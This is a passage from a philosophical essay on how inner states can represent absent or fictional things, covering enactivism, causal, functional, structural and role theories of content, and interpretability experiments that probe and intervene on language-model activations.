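The ball rolls downhill and settles in a valley. The number *k* depends on the rod, and we can take longer rods to give lower values. When *k* is −1, the only valley is at a positive value of *x*, which stands for "yes". When *k* is +1, the only valley is at a negative value, which stands for "no". Between about −0.385 and +0.385 there are two valleys, and the ball stays in whichever one it is already in. Someone who starts with short rods would therefore keep saying "no" to some rods of middling length, even though she would have said "yes" to them if she had started with long rods. The 1994 model also lets *k* shift with repeated trials, which can make the answer switch early instead of late.

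Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that judgements about whether an action is possible can be understood in terms of changing "basins of attraction", the regions from which the ball rolls into a particular valley. This is a real alternative to the view that people compare an inner estimate of their reach with an inner estimate of the distance. A simple comparison would give the same answer for the same rod whatever came before it. But a representationalist could add a tendency to repeat the previous answer, or to react against it, and might then predict much the same pattern.

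The bigger problem for extending the model is that the rod and the object were both present, and only the reaching was imagined. The rod sets *k*, and the equation gives the result from *k*. A similar equation might describe someone wavering between "I would have caught it" and "I would have missed it anyway", but *k* would have to come from a departure that never happened, and the model doesn't explain how it could. It also doesn't explain how Shapiro remembers his house or why the shopper wants coffee.

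Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin's radical enactivism offers more of an explanation of thought about the absent. According to Rolla's *Do babies represent?*, they hold that the information found in nature is only covariation. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they can't be wrong about it. Hutto and Myin argue that nobody has shown how to get content out of covariation, which they call the Hard Problem of Content. They conclude that basic cognition, such as perceiving and moving, has no content. They hold that content arrived with public symbols such as clay tokens and, much later, writing, and that thinking about the future and recalling the past grew out of the long use of these symbols.

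"If I had left at five, I would have caught it" is a sentence of a public language, and a colleague with a timetable can show that it is false. Radical enactivism therefore explains better than the other accounts how the traveller's judgement can be wrong. It explains less clearly what happens when she makes the judgement silently. The usual answer is that people internalise what they first learned to do aloud, as children move from counting on their fingers to counting in their heads. Schlosser objects that an internalised ability must be either a representation or a disposition, the same choice he offers about plans. He also thinks the explanation gets the order wrong, because a child must be able to share plans with other people before she can learn a language from them.

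Experiments with infants challenge the view more directly. Rolla accepts that the view would fail if babies represented their surroundings before they could speak. In a 1991 study by Baillargeon and DeVos, infants aged about three and a half months watched short and tall toy carrots slide behind a screen. The experimenters then cut a window in the upper half of the screen, so that the tall carrot should have been visible as it passed, but they secretly hid it. The infants looked longer than they did when the short carrot passed out of sight below the window. Many psychologists infer that infants represent the carrot while it is hidden.

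Rolla replies that this inference assumes that whatever explains behaviour in strange laboratory conditions also operates in ordinary ones. In his view, the infants have embodied habits of anticipation, and they look longer because something they anticipated didn't happen. That may be right, but the infants had only seen carrots pass behind a screen with no window, so they couldn't have learned from those trials that a tall carrot would appear in a window. And if they anticipated the tall carrot but not the short one, something must have kept track of the carrot's height after it went out of sight, and calling this an anticipation doesn't settle whether it has content.

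### Ouagadougou and Radagast

The cases so far involve people's own breakfasts, houses and trains, but most of what people know concerns things they have never encountered. Chapman (2015) gives two examples in *Comments on “A billion tiny spooks”*, a discussion on his website. He knows that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, although he has never been there and wouldn't recognise the city. He also knows that Radagast was a wizard, although Radagast is a fictional character of Tolkien's.

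Chapman, who used to work in AI, has no objection to saying that neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, since a fairly direct causal path connects the edge to them. He thinks it is a mistake to use the same word for knowledge about Ouagadougou. He says that knowledge is socially distributed. Some of it is in his head, but it also depends on other people, who could get him to the city if he needed to go.

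One commenter replied that a person who knows the capital of Burkina Faso could spend two weeks alone in a room and still give the right answer. This shows that she doesn't need other people when she answers, but she may still have needed them to learn the answer, and "Ouagadougou" might not name anything if nobody else had ever used it. Chapman could accept this and still hold that the word's meaning depends on a community.

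In a different reply in 2020, Kaj Sotala argued that a longer causal chain is still a causal chain. An official decision made Ouagadougou the capital, documents recorded it, an encyclopedia repeated it and a reader remembered it. The chain continues when someone asks the reader about the capital and the memory leads her to answer. For Radagast, the chain starts when Tolkien writes the book. Chapman didn't answer this directly. He said that philosophers had explored all the possible positions in the 1980s and found none of them satisfactory, and closed the comments.

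Sotala is right that indirectness alone is no obstacle. But the chain for Ouagadougou also runs through officials, printers and an encyclopedia, and the reader's memory isn't about any of them. Something has to pick out the city from the other links. Radagast raises the same problem as Atlantis, since no link in the chain for Radagast is a wizard. Sotala's chain gives an alternative to the claim that the knowledge is spread across a community, since it ends with a state in one person's head that causes her to give the right answer, but it doesn't account for that state's content.

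### A model that runs on text alone

A language model relates to Ouagadougou much as Chapman does, except that the model has never been anywhere. Sotala says his account would apply equally to a robot with his history, and a similar chain runs through the training text to a model's weights. Chapman thinks computers make the difficulty easier to see. He asks what physical property could make something inside a computer represent the fact that George Washington was the first president.

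Most enactivists would not expect their account of people to apply to such a model. Kiverstein and Rietveld distinguish living systems, which have their own purposes because they have to keep themselves alive, from systems like thermostats, whose purposes come from their designers. They put all computational systems in the second group. Stephen Downes reports that Birhane and McGann hold a related view, describing cognition in terms of embodiment, participation and precariousness. A model has no body to maintain, and nothing happens to it if it names the wrong capital.

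Kiverstein and Rietveld say that computational systems must rely on internal representations and programmed goals because they have no purposes of their own. They add that these are representations from an observer's point of view. So their argument that people can do without representations gives no reason to think that a language model can. It also doesn't show that a model has representations in the sense that matters here, since observers can describe almost anything as representing something. Their contrast between people and computational systems also fits older programs better than trained networks, because nobody programmed a state about Texas into the model that completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin".

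One could explain thought about the absent as a skill without requiring the thinker to be alive. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that children learn to think about abstract things through strict training in how other people go on in conversation. A language model is also strictly trained in how people go on, and it picks up regularities like the one between beer and refrigerators, or between "Dallas" and "Texas". This explains how "Dallas" can guide a model towards "Austin", but the explanation covers the model's ability as a whole and leaves open whether the steps between the two words include a state about Texas. Unlike a model trained only on text, the child also learns through conversation that directs her attention to things she and the adult can both see and handle.

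Radical enactivism gives a more definite answer. If content belongs to public symbols, then a model that writes "Dallas is in Texas" has produced something with content, at least for the people who read it. That doesn't show that the activity inside the model before it writes has content. Rolla says that even in people, public symbols are not mental representations in the classic sense, so training on many of them would not by itself put content into a network's hidden layers. Someone might argue that a model takes part in a practice when people correct its answers and further training changes it accordingly. Hutto and Myin's view might accommodate that, but participation would give more support to the claim that the model's sentences have content than to any claim about its activations.

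Chapman goes further and suggests that all meaning comes from possible interpretation by someone else. On that view, people have no special power of meaning that machines lack, and a pattern of activity that researchers can read as "Texas" might have as much meaning as a note on paper. But the pattern helped produce "Austin" before any researcher read it, so this kind of meaning couldn't explain why the model gave that answer.

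The mechanistic approach carries over to language models most easily, because it doesn't require a system to have a body or belong to a community. Researchers can trace the chain of activations that leads a network to output the word "Austin". If the tracing is complete, someone who rejects representations can say that the label "Texas" is only a convenient name for one of the steps. A representationalist then has to show that treating the step as being about Texas explains something the causes alone do not, such as the difference between a right answer and a mistake.

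## When an inner state has content

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that occurs between "Dallas" and "Austin", and someone labels it "Texas". Claiming that the pattern is about Texas, regardless of its label, requires a theory of content, which explains what makes a physical state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have tried to explain this by a state's causes, its function, its resemblance to what it represents, and its role in the larger system. They developed these theories mostly for people and animals that encounter many of the things they think about, so a state that is active while its object is absent is a hard test for all of them.

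### Causes and correlations

On the simplest theories, a state is about whatever reliably causes it, or whatever it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard mathematical measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning Y. Suppose half the prompts in a test set are about Texas. Before looking inside the model, a researcher has one bit of uncertainty about whether a given prompt is about Texas. If the pattern is active on exactly the Texas prompts, checking it removes all of that uncertainty, so the pattern carries one bit of information about whether the prompt is about Texas. If its activity is independent of the topic, it carries no information about it.

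This measure can handle absence, since the pattern can carry information about Texas on a prompt that mentions only Dallas, but the pattern also carries information about too many other things. If the prompts about Texas are exactly those that contain "Texas", "Dallas", "Houston" or "the Lone Star State", the pattern also carries one bit about whether the prompt contains an expression from that list. Nothing in the formula makes the pattern about the place rather than the list. The formula is also symmetrical, so Texas carries as much information about the pattern as the pattern does about Texas, although nobody thinks that Texas is about the pattern.

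The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a difficulty of this kind the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren explain it with a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog but that a horse causes one night, in poor light. We want to say that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning would turn every error into a correct representation of something more complicated.

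Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem. Yetman describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes, small networks used to detect a property from a model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones in the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a property that accompanies truth in the original statements but not in general, which made it hard to distinguish from truth without testing the negations.

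A thought's cause is often something other than its object, even when the thinker makes no mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought isn't about the question, and she doesn't falsely believe that a dog is in front of her. Thoughts about absent things normally arise this way. In the Dallas prompt, the word "Dallas" plays the same causal role as the question about Fido.

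A state that is active when its object is missing could be a thought about the absent thing or a false alarm about something present. A smoke detector set off by burnt toast is giving a false alarm, not thinking about a house fire. If the Texas pattern means that the word "Texas" is in the text, it is a false alarm on the Dallas prompt. If it means that the text contains some expression from the list, it is correct but concerns only what is present. If it means that the state in question is Texas, it is correct and concerns something the prompt never mentions. The pattern has the same causes on all three readings, so we can't tell from its causes which reading is right.

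Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence, which he first published in 1987 and refined in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. One of the Gifford Lectures illustrates it with the word "cat", which people say in response to cats but also to cat pictures, cat statues and the sound "meow". If cats didn't cause people to say "cat", these other things wouldn't either. Fodor thought the dependence doesn't run the other way, since people could still call cats "cats" in a world without statues. The word is therefore about cats, the cause the others depend on.

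On this theory, the model's pattern is about Texas if "Dallas" activates it only because something more basic does. But the more basic cause inside a text-only model would seem to be the *word* "Texas", which would make the pattern about a word. It also isn't clear that the dependence holds, since a model trained on text with every "Texas" deleted might still form a pattern that linked Dallas, Houston and Austin, and use it in much the same way. The theory also does badly with Atlantis, which has never caused anything. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) raise a more general objection in *Robustness without asymmetry*, arguing that Fodor fails to give conditions for content that are both sufficient and naturalistic, that is, free of any appeal to meaning.

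### Functions

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by its function. *Is there a future for AI without representation? (2025)* contrasts a thermometer with a rock. A warm rock also carries information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. The thermometer can be wrong because it can fail to perform that function, whereas information in this sense is always true.

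For animals, functions can come from natural selection. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. Frogs kept this habit because those things were usually flies, which frogs eat. A frog that catches one that isn't a fly has failed, even though the usual stimulus caused it to snap. This avoids the disjunction problem by giving flies a special status among the causes of snapping, since only they explain why the habit survived.

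This approach also gives a better answer to the question about false alarms. A detector's function is to go off when its object is present, so it malfunctions if it goes off at any other time. But an inner state could have the function of helping a system deal with something that is elsewhere, and then the object's absence would not indicate a malfunction. A pattern in the model would be about Texas if training had kept it because it helped the model handle questions whose answers depend on Texas. The pattern would then be working properly when active on the Dallas prompt, but malfunctioning if active on a prompt about Tulsa, where the relevant state is Oklahoma.

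The best-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy would talk and act just as the man does, but it has no history of selection or learning, so on the classical version of the theory none of its states would be about anything. Many people find that hard to believe. According to Landau and Keren, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that the copy would have no settled contents at first, but holds that it would acquire them as it learned from its successes and failures.

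A language model has a training history, so it isn't a Swampman, but the example still matters for what counts as evidence of content. If training produced one file of weights and a random number generator happened to produce an identical file, every experiment on the two running models would give the same results. If function depends on history, only the trained model has states with content, so researchers can't establish content just by changing activations and observing the effects. They also need to know what the training rewarded.

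### Structures

A map of Texas works as well in Paris as in Dallas, so maps are an attractive model for thought about absent things. On structural theories, a set of inner states represents a set of things if relations among the states match relations among the things. The two kinds of relation can differ. For example, the strength of connections between cells could match the distances between places.

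Williams describes the standard example, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections. In some models of how rats plan routes, the network can also run "offline", using these connections to find a short way to a goal. A cell would then be active for a place where the rat isn't. If the cell were only a detector, this would be a false alarm. But if the models are right, the rat is using the cell's activity to choose a route through that place, not as a sign that it has arrived. This suggests that we can tell a thought about something absent from a false alarm by looking at what the rest of the system does with the state.

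For the language model, a pattern would be about Texas because of its place among other patterns. It might relate to the pattern for Austin as the pattern for France relates to the pattern for Paris, and it might lie near the pattern for Oklahoma. These relations could hold whether or not the prompt names Texas. Atlantis is a harder case because there is no island for the patterns to match, although they could match what people have written about it.

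Resemblance alone does not make an inner state a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that resemblance usually runs both ways, while representation doesn't. Resemblance is also very easy to find. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents the asteroids. He therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. Its processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among the inner states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things they are supposed to represent. The colours of neurons would fail the first condition even if slight differences in colour matched something in the world, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The frog's neural activity fails the second, because the frog's success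 does not depend on how well that activity matches the asteroids.

Williams finds some evidence for causal sensitivity in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They asked language models questions about capitals and found that certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, after which the model answered "Warsaw" instead of "Poland". When they added this vector to the activations for other prompts, it pushed the model towards "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. It often only raised the right city's rank among the possible answers, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Still, the experiment suggests that one relation between vectors, the step from country to capital, affects what these models do. It doesn't show the same for other relations that researchers have found in activations, such as distance.

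### Roles

The remaining family of theories identifies a state's content by its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it produces. A pattern would be about Texas because "Dallas" and "Houston" lead to it, because together with "capital" it leads to "Austin", and because together with a question about neighbouring states it leads to "Oklahoma". None of this requires Texas to be present. These theories also handle fiction more easily than the others do, because a pattern for Atlantis could have a causal role linking Plato, an island and the bottom of the sea.

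The weakness of this approach is that it explains one state's content by relating it to other states. If the pattern for Texas gets its content partly from its link to "Austin", something must explain why "Austin" is about a city. Otherwise the theory describes relations among states that may not be about anything. Many philosophers therefore use causal role to explain the content of states in the middle of a process, and something else to explain the content of its inputs and outputs.

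### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding, whose 2023 paper both Yetman and Geiger and his co-authors discuss, turned ideas from these theories into criteria that researchers can apply to a language model. As Yetman quotes them, they concern a property Z, a task D, a system S and the activations that the system produces for the inputs in D:

- **Information.** The pattern of activations for the task bears information about Z.
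- **Use.** The system uses the information that the pattern bears about Z to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It should be possible, at least in principle, for the activations produced by an input in D to misrepresent Z with respect to that input.

The use criterion excludes information that is present but unused. *Use and usability (2026)* makes a similar point about brains. If a state in one area can't affect any other area, it has no part in producing behaviour, however easily a scientist could decode it.

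Yetman accepts something close to the first two criteria but rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. He thinks four conditions are jointly sufficient for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state has a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He argues that accurate representation doesn't always explain success, and misrepresentation doesn't always explain failure. For example, a driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she holds the compass the wrong way round, while a driver whose map is accurate only for the highways will do well if she stays on them.

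This shows that success and failure depend on more than accuracy. But Yetman's argument doesn't address another reason to require the possibility of misrepresentation. We need this criterion to settle what a state is about, even if it doesn't help predict whether the system will succeed. The second driver's map counts as mostly inaccurate only because it is a map of Toronto. If nothing settled which city it represents, it might just as well be an accurate map of an imaginary city with Toronto's highways.

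Yetman's other complaint, that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, is more persuasive. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get between any two points in the city. Likewise, if a pattern represents Texas, it should help explain how the model answers questions about the governor and the neighbouring states as well as the capital.

### Testing the criteria by intervention

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, show how to test all three criteria by changing a system's inner states. Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and must judge whether the relation within each pair is the same. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does.

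A simple algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match, B₂ is 1 if the faces have the same expression, and each is 0 otherwise. The algorithm answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. B₂ seems to have the content that the two faces have the same expression, although no single object in the display has that property.

B₂ meets the information criterion because its value always agrees with whether the faces match when the system runs normally. To test whether the system uses B₂, a researcher sets its value by hand. Suppose the display has two identical diamonds and two smiling faces, so both variables are 1 and the answer is "yes". If the researcher changes B₂ to 0 and leaves everything else alone, the answer becomes "no". This change also shows what misrepresentation would be. B₂ has the value for faces that differ, although the faces match, and the system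 gives the answer that would be correct if they differed.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network in which two hidden units together play the role of B₂. One unit computes how far the number for the first face exceeds the number for the second, the other computes the reverse, and both give zero instead of a negative result. The two units are equal exactly when the faces match. Neither unit alone represents sameness, so the vehicle is the pair. Networks trained on the task are less tidy. In earlier work on such a network, Geiger and several co-authors found no set of neurons that matched a variable directly, but they found the algorithm after rotating the space of activations, that is, looking along new directions instead of at single neurons. How much freedom researchers should have in choosing these directions is a separate problem, because with enough freedom they could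 find almost any algorithm.

The method relies on an explicit assumption by Geiger and colleagues that the inputs represent shapes and faces and the output represents "yes" or "no". They ask only how the states in between get their content. For a language model, this assumption covers much of what is in dispute. A state that links the input "Dallas" to the output "Austin" in the right way is plausibly about Texas if the input and output are about cities. But if they are only strings of letters to the model, the state in between might be only about strings too.

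The disjunction problem also comes back when the network makes a mistake on its own. Suppose it judges one particular pair of different faces to be the same, and gives the wrong answer as a result. We could say that it implements the simple algorithm imperfectly and has misrepresented these faces, or that it perfectly implements a slightly different algorithm, with a variable that means "the faces are the same, or they are this odd pair". Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prefer some algorithms over others that may fit the network more exactly.

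They defend the preference on the ground that the simple algorithm yields predictions about new cases. Suppose a child who has learned the task with shapes and faces can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the simple algorithm, she should be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces. If she can't, her inner state represents sameness within some limited range at best. The odd algorithm yields no prediction about arrows. This is a good reason to prefer the simple one, but it makes content depend partly on what researchers want to explain. A teleosemantic theory could supply a standard that depends less on their interests, because training corrected the network for calling different faces the same. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that the wider system may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it.

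The same methods could apply to the Dallas prompt. If a pattern represents Texas, replacing it with the pattern for another state should make the model answer with that state's capital, or with its governor if the question is about governors. This would also help test whether the pattern is a false alarm. If the model used the pattern to answer "Does this text contain the word 'Texas'?" and wrongly said yes, that would be evidence that it treats the pattern as a sign of something present. If it said no but still used the pattern to reach "Austin", it would be much more plausible that the pattern represents a state the text doesn't mention.

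### Text or world

Even a pattern that passes these tests might be about the word "Texas" and the words that appear near it, rather than the place. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a highly intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then eventually cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It can send sensible messages about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way of connecting the signal to one. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

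One reply is that the model's states correlate with words, and words correlate with things, so the states carry information about things indirectly. Williams doesn't reject this, but he points out that people very often use words for things that aren't present, including past, possible and fictional things. The correlation between words and things is therefore weak for the absent and counterfactual things that matter most here.

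A structural correspondence between activations and things in the world does not by itself settle what the activations represent. Williams reports a study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard map of how colours look. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activations of other models that follow the dates of events and the locations of places. But people's use of colour words also reflects how colours look, so activations that match the use of the words will match the colours as a side effect. To decide whether the activations represent the colours or the use of the words, we need to know which match accounts for the model's success.

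Williams proposes an experiment using countries whose capital isn't the city people most often mention alongside them. Sydney may be mentioned most often with Australia, for example, and Lagos with Nigeria. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit either the facts about capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change helps the model more. For Texas, the researcher might compare Austin with Houston.

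The closest thing to this that Williams describes is a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from two models' activations, then pushed the activations closer to the city's true coordinates or further away. Pushing them away made the models clearly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. Williams objects that the researchers didn't compare this with changing how well the activations fit word statistics, so they can't tell which correspondence matters more. He also thinks they used the wrong measure of success, because training had taught these models only to predict likely words. The second objection seems less serious, since for most cities the true country is probably also the most likely word.

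Networks that learned to play the board game Othello are an older and simpler case. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained one on millions of game transcripts, which listed moves such as "A4", with nothing about the rules or the board. Yetman reports that the network, at its best, chose legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible game tree, it still chose legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on games from the whole tree, so it could hardly have been looking up memorised sequences. Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple probe could detect from the network's activations whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the activations to flip a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

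These results are good evidence that the network has information about the board and uses it, and they also show why researchers have to test the two separately. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the network often settled on a move before it had worked out the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then. At that point the network may have information about the board without using it much. But the experiments can't show whether the network represents the board or only the transcript. The moves and the rules completely determine the position, so a record of the board would be the same thing as a well-organised summary of the transcript. The Texas example is different because the Dallas prompt doesn't determine which state Dallas is in, and because there is a real Texas for the model to be right or wrong about.

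### What training can supply

Williams's proposed experiment with capitals needs a measure of success, which depends on the model's task. He thinks a model's training history determines its task, although knowing the task doesn't by itself show whether the model relies on a match with the world or with the text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

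Pre-training, the first stage of training, rewards only the prediction of the next word, so a likely but false continuation counts as a success. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of predicting words. It might still represent real capital cities to help it do so, but its training gives no special reason to expect this. In further training, people rate the answers of many models, often for honesty and helpfulness as well as style, so they can rate an answer lower because it is false. Williams argues that models trained in this way can have tasks that involve getting the facts right, which gives more reason to expect them to have states whose function is to match the world.

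The contrast is helpful, but it may be less sharp than Williams makes it. Raters reward answers they *believe* are true, and in the Kraków example most of them would still reward "Warsaw". But their beliefs depend on the world, and they can look things up, so their ratings connect the model to the facts in a way that word prediction doesn't. It is also unclear which states benefit. A model probably learns to complete the Dallas prompt in pre-training. If no rater ever saw an answer that depended on where Dallas is, it isn't obvious that later training gave the pattern for Texas a new function.

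In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks the more basic question of how a system with no representations could acquire its first ones, and argues that the main theories of mind don't answer it. Teleosemantics starts from natural selection, which doesn't presuppose representations. But the theory gives content only to states that another part of the system already uses in the right way, and Wu objects that it takes this organised use for granted.

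Wu distinguishes statistical encodings in language models, which capture regularities in the training data, from what the paper calls content-manipulable representations. A content-manipulable representation must meet three requirements. It must stand for a target. Later operations must be sensitive to what it is about, not just to its position among other encodings. It must also be capable of being wrong in a way that the system's own organisation registers, which is a stricter requirement than Harding's. Wu doesn't claim that language models lack such representations, only that fluent text doesn't show that they have them.

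The worry about use has a partial answer. Training adjusts the layers that produce a state and the later layers that respond to it at the same time, in small steps, so neither has to be in place first. If the later layers respond even slightly to a faint pattern, training could strengthen both the pattern and the response. Wu could accept this as an explanation of how encodings become useful and still ask when the later layers start responding to *Texas* and not just to a region of activation space. If the layers already respond in every way that Texas would require, it isn't clear what further fact would settle that question. The main disagreement may be over the strict requirement about recognising errors, because a finished model's weights no longer change when it gets something wrong.

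Wu cites evidence that language models do well where familiar word patterns point to the right answer and worse where they don't. In one study, performance dropped when the researchers removed common-sense associations from a problem but kept its logic the same. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since. The studies also measured only answers, and a model could represent Texas and still reason badly about it. But Wu's idea of testing cases where statistics and content would lead to different answers is good, and it is close to Williams's proposal about capitals.

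### Conditions for the evidence to meet

The following conditions combine Harding's criteria with the requirements for representing an absent target. Texas is the example here, but the conditions apply to any target that the input doesn't mention.

1. **Information.** The pattern is active when Texas matters to the input, including on inputs that don't name it, and it isn't tied to one short list of words.
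2. **Use.** Changing the pattern changes what the model does in the way its supposed content predicts, on several tasks that involve Texas.
3. **Error.** There are inputs on which the pattern would be wrong, by a standard that researchers didn't invent to fit the model's mistakes. What training rewarded could supply one.
4. **Absence.** The model uses the pattern to deal with Texas, and doesn't treat it as a sign that the word "Texas" is in the text.
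5. **Generalisation.** The pattern does the same work on inputs other than those that researchers used to find it.
6. **World.** Where the facts about Texas differ from the statistics of the words, the model's success depends on how well the pattern fits the facts. A claim that the pattern is only about text doesn't need this condition.

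## How combining parts can give content about what is not there

Most theories of content have trouble explaining how a state can represent something that doesn't exist, such as Atlantis, because they tie the state's content to something real, such as its usual cause or something it resembles. The combinatorial theory of representation avoids this problem by explaining content in two steps. First, simple representations get their content from contact with real things, in whatever way the right theory of content describes. Then a complex representation gets its content from the contents of its parts and how they are combined, so what it represents doesn't need to exist.

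The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the standard example in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone who thinks of a golden mountain, he wrote, only joins the ideas of gold and of a mountain, which she already had. He thought the mind could rearrange, enlarge or reduce the materials that experience supplies, but could not create new ones. As evidence, he pointed out that a blind man has no idea of colours, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea that did not come from experience.

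The thought of a golden mountain has a definite content, even though no golden mountain has ever caused anyone to have it. It applies to a thing only if that thing is both golden and a mountain. A person can falsely believe that there is a golden mountain in Peru with only enough contact with the world to learn about gold, mountains and Peru. Similarly, a thinker who can represent Texas, Houston and the relation between a state and its capital could represent Houston as the capital of Texas, even if nobody had ever suggested it.

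### Whether the state has the parts

Contents can have parts even when the inner states that carry them do not. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorised what each of the 100 sentences means. Both understand the whole language, and some philosophers, including Quine, doubted that behaviour could show which kind of speaker someone is. Evans suggested telling them apart by introducing a new name in a single sentence. The first speaker should then understand the other nine sentences that contain the name, but the second will have learned only the one sentence.

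The combinatorial theory concerns speakers of the first kind. Its best-known defence is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), published when many psychologists were taking up connectionism. Connectionists model the mind with neural networks, the forerunners of today's language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might be such a network, but denied that this described thinking itself. They held that people think in a "language of thought", a system of inner representations that combine much as words do.

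"Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) compares two machines that can infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P, whatever P and Q are. The expression "A and B" contains "A", and the machine responds to that part. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way if someone changed the labels. Similarly, when researchers label a direction in a language model "golden mountain", the two words in the label are no evidence that the direction has one part for gold and another for mountains.

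### Productivity and systematicity

The first of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments is an old one, which they trace to Noam Chomsky's work on language:

1. Apart from limits of memory, attention and lifespan, there is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person can think.
2. A person has only a finite stock of simple representations.
3. A finite stock can yield unlimited thoughts only if there are rules for building complex representations out of simpler ones, and the rules can apply again to their own results.
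4. So people's thoughts involve complex representations whose content depends on their parts.

Most of the doubts concern the first premise. As Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) acknowledge in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, nobody has direct evidence of infinitely complex thoughts, because real thinkers run out of time and memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that people understand longer sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limits lie in their resources and not in what they know. But they don't insist on this, and rest their case on a second argument that doesn't need infinity:

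1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for other relations.
2. This regularity is not an accident, so it needs an explanation.
3. If each thought were a state without parts, a mind could easily have one of the two thoughts and lack the other.
4. If both thoughts have the same parts, each part means the same in both, and either person can fill either role, then a mind that can form one thought can form the other.
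5. Nobody has a better explanation.
6. So thoughts have parts that combine in this way.

They call this regularity systematicity. It makes the argument relevant to absent things because the second thought may concern something that has never happened. For example, someone who has only seen John love the girl can still wonder whether she loves him.

The fifth premise has held up least well. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the reply that a network could have a node for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl". They answered that a connectionist would also have to explain why networks turn out that way. Training may now provide that explanation. Russin and colleagues review findings suggesting that learning to predict large amounts of text can teach a network to combine familiar parts in new ways, although nobody designed it to. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy,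 implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already objected that connectionists did not do without structured representations, since several had tried to build them into networks. If so, the argument can still show that thinkers need combinable parts, but it doesn't count against networks that have them.

### Evans's constraint and the newer defence

Fodor and Pylyshyn treat systematicity as a fact about minds. Evans's generality constraint makes something similar a condition of having thoughts at all. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any other property G she has a concept of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* she can think about. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as the number seven being asleep.

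By Evans's standard, a state that led a model to answer "Austin" but had no effect on its answers to other questions about Texas would not be a concept of Texas. It might still carry information about Texas in some simpler way, as a bee's inner states might carry information about a flower bed, and so have content. But it couldn't help explain how the model represents a Texas different from the real one.

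Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, defend the language of thought without relying much on either of the 1988 arguments. They point out that maps also have parts that combine, so combination alone isn't enough for a language. They list six properties that they expect to find together, though a system might lack some of them:

- A representation has separate parts, and removing one leaves the others intact.
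- Roles and the things that fill them are independent, so "John" is the same symbol whether he loves or someone loves him.
- Predicates apply to subjects, giving something true or false.
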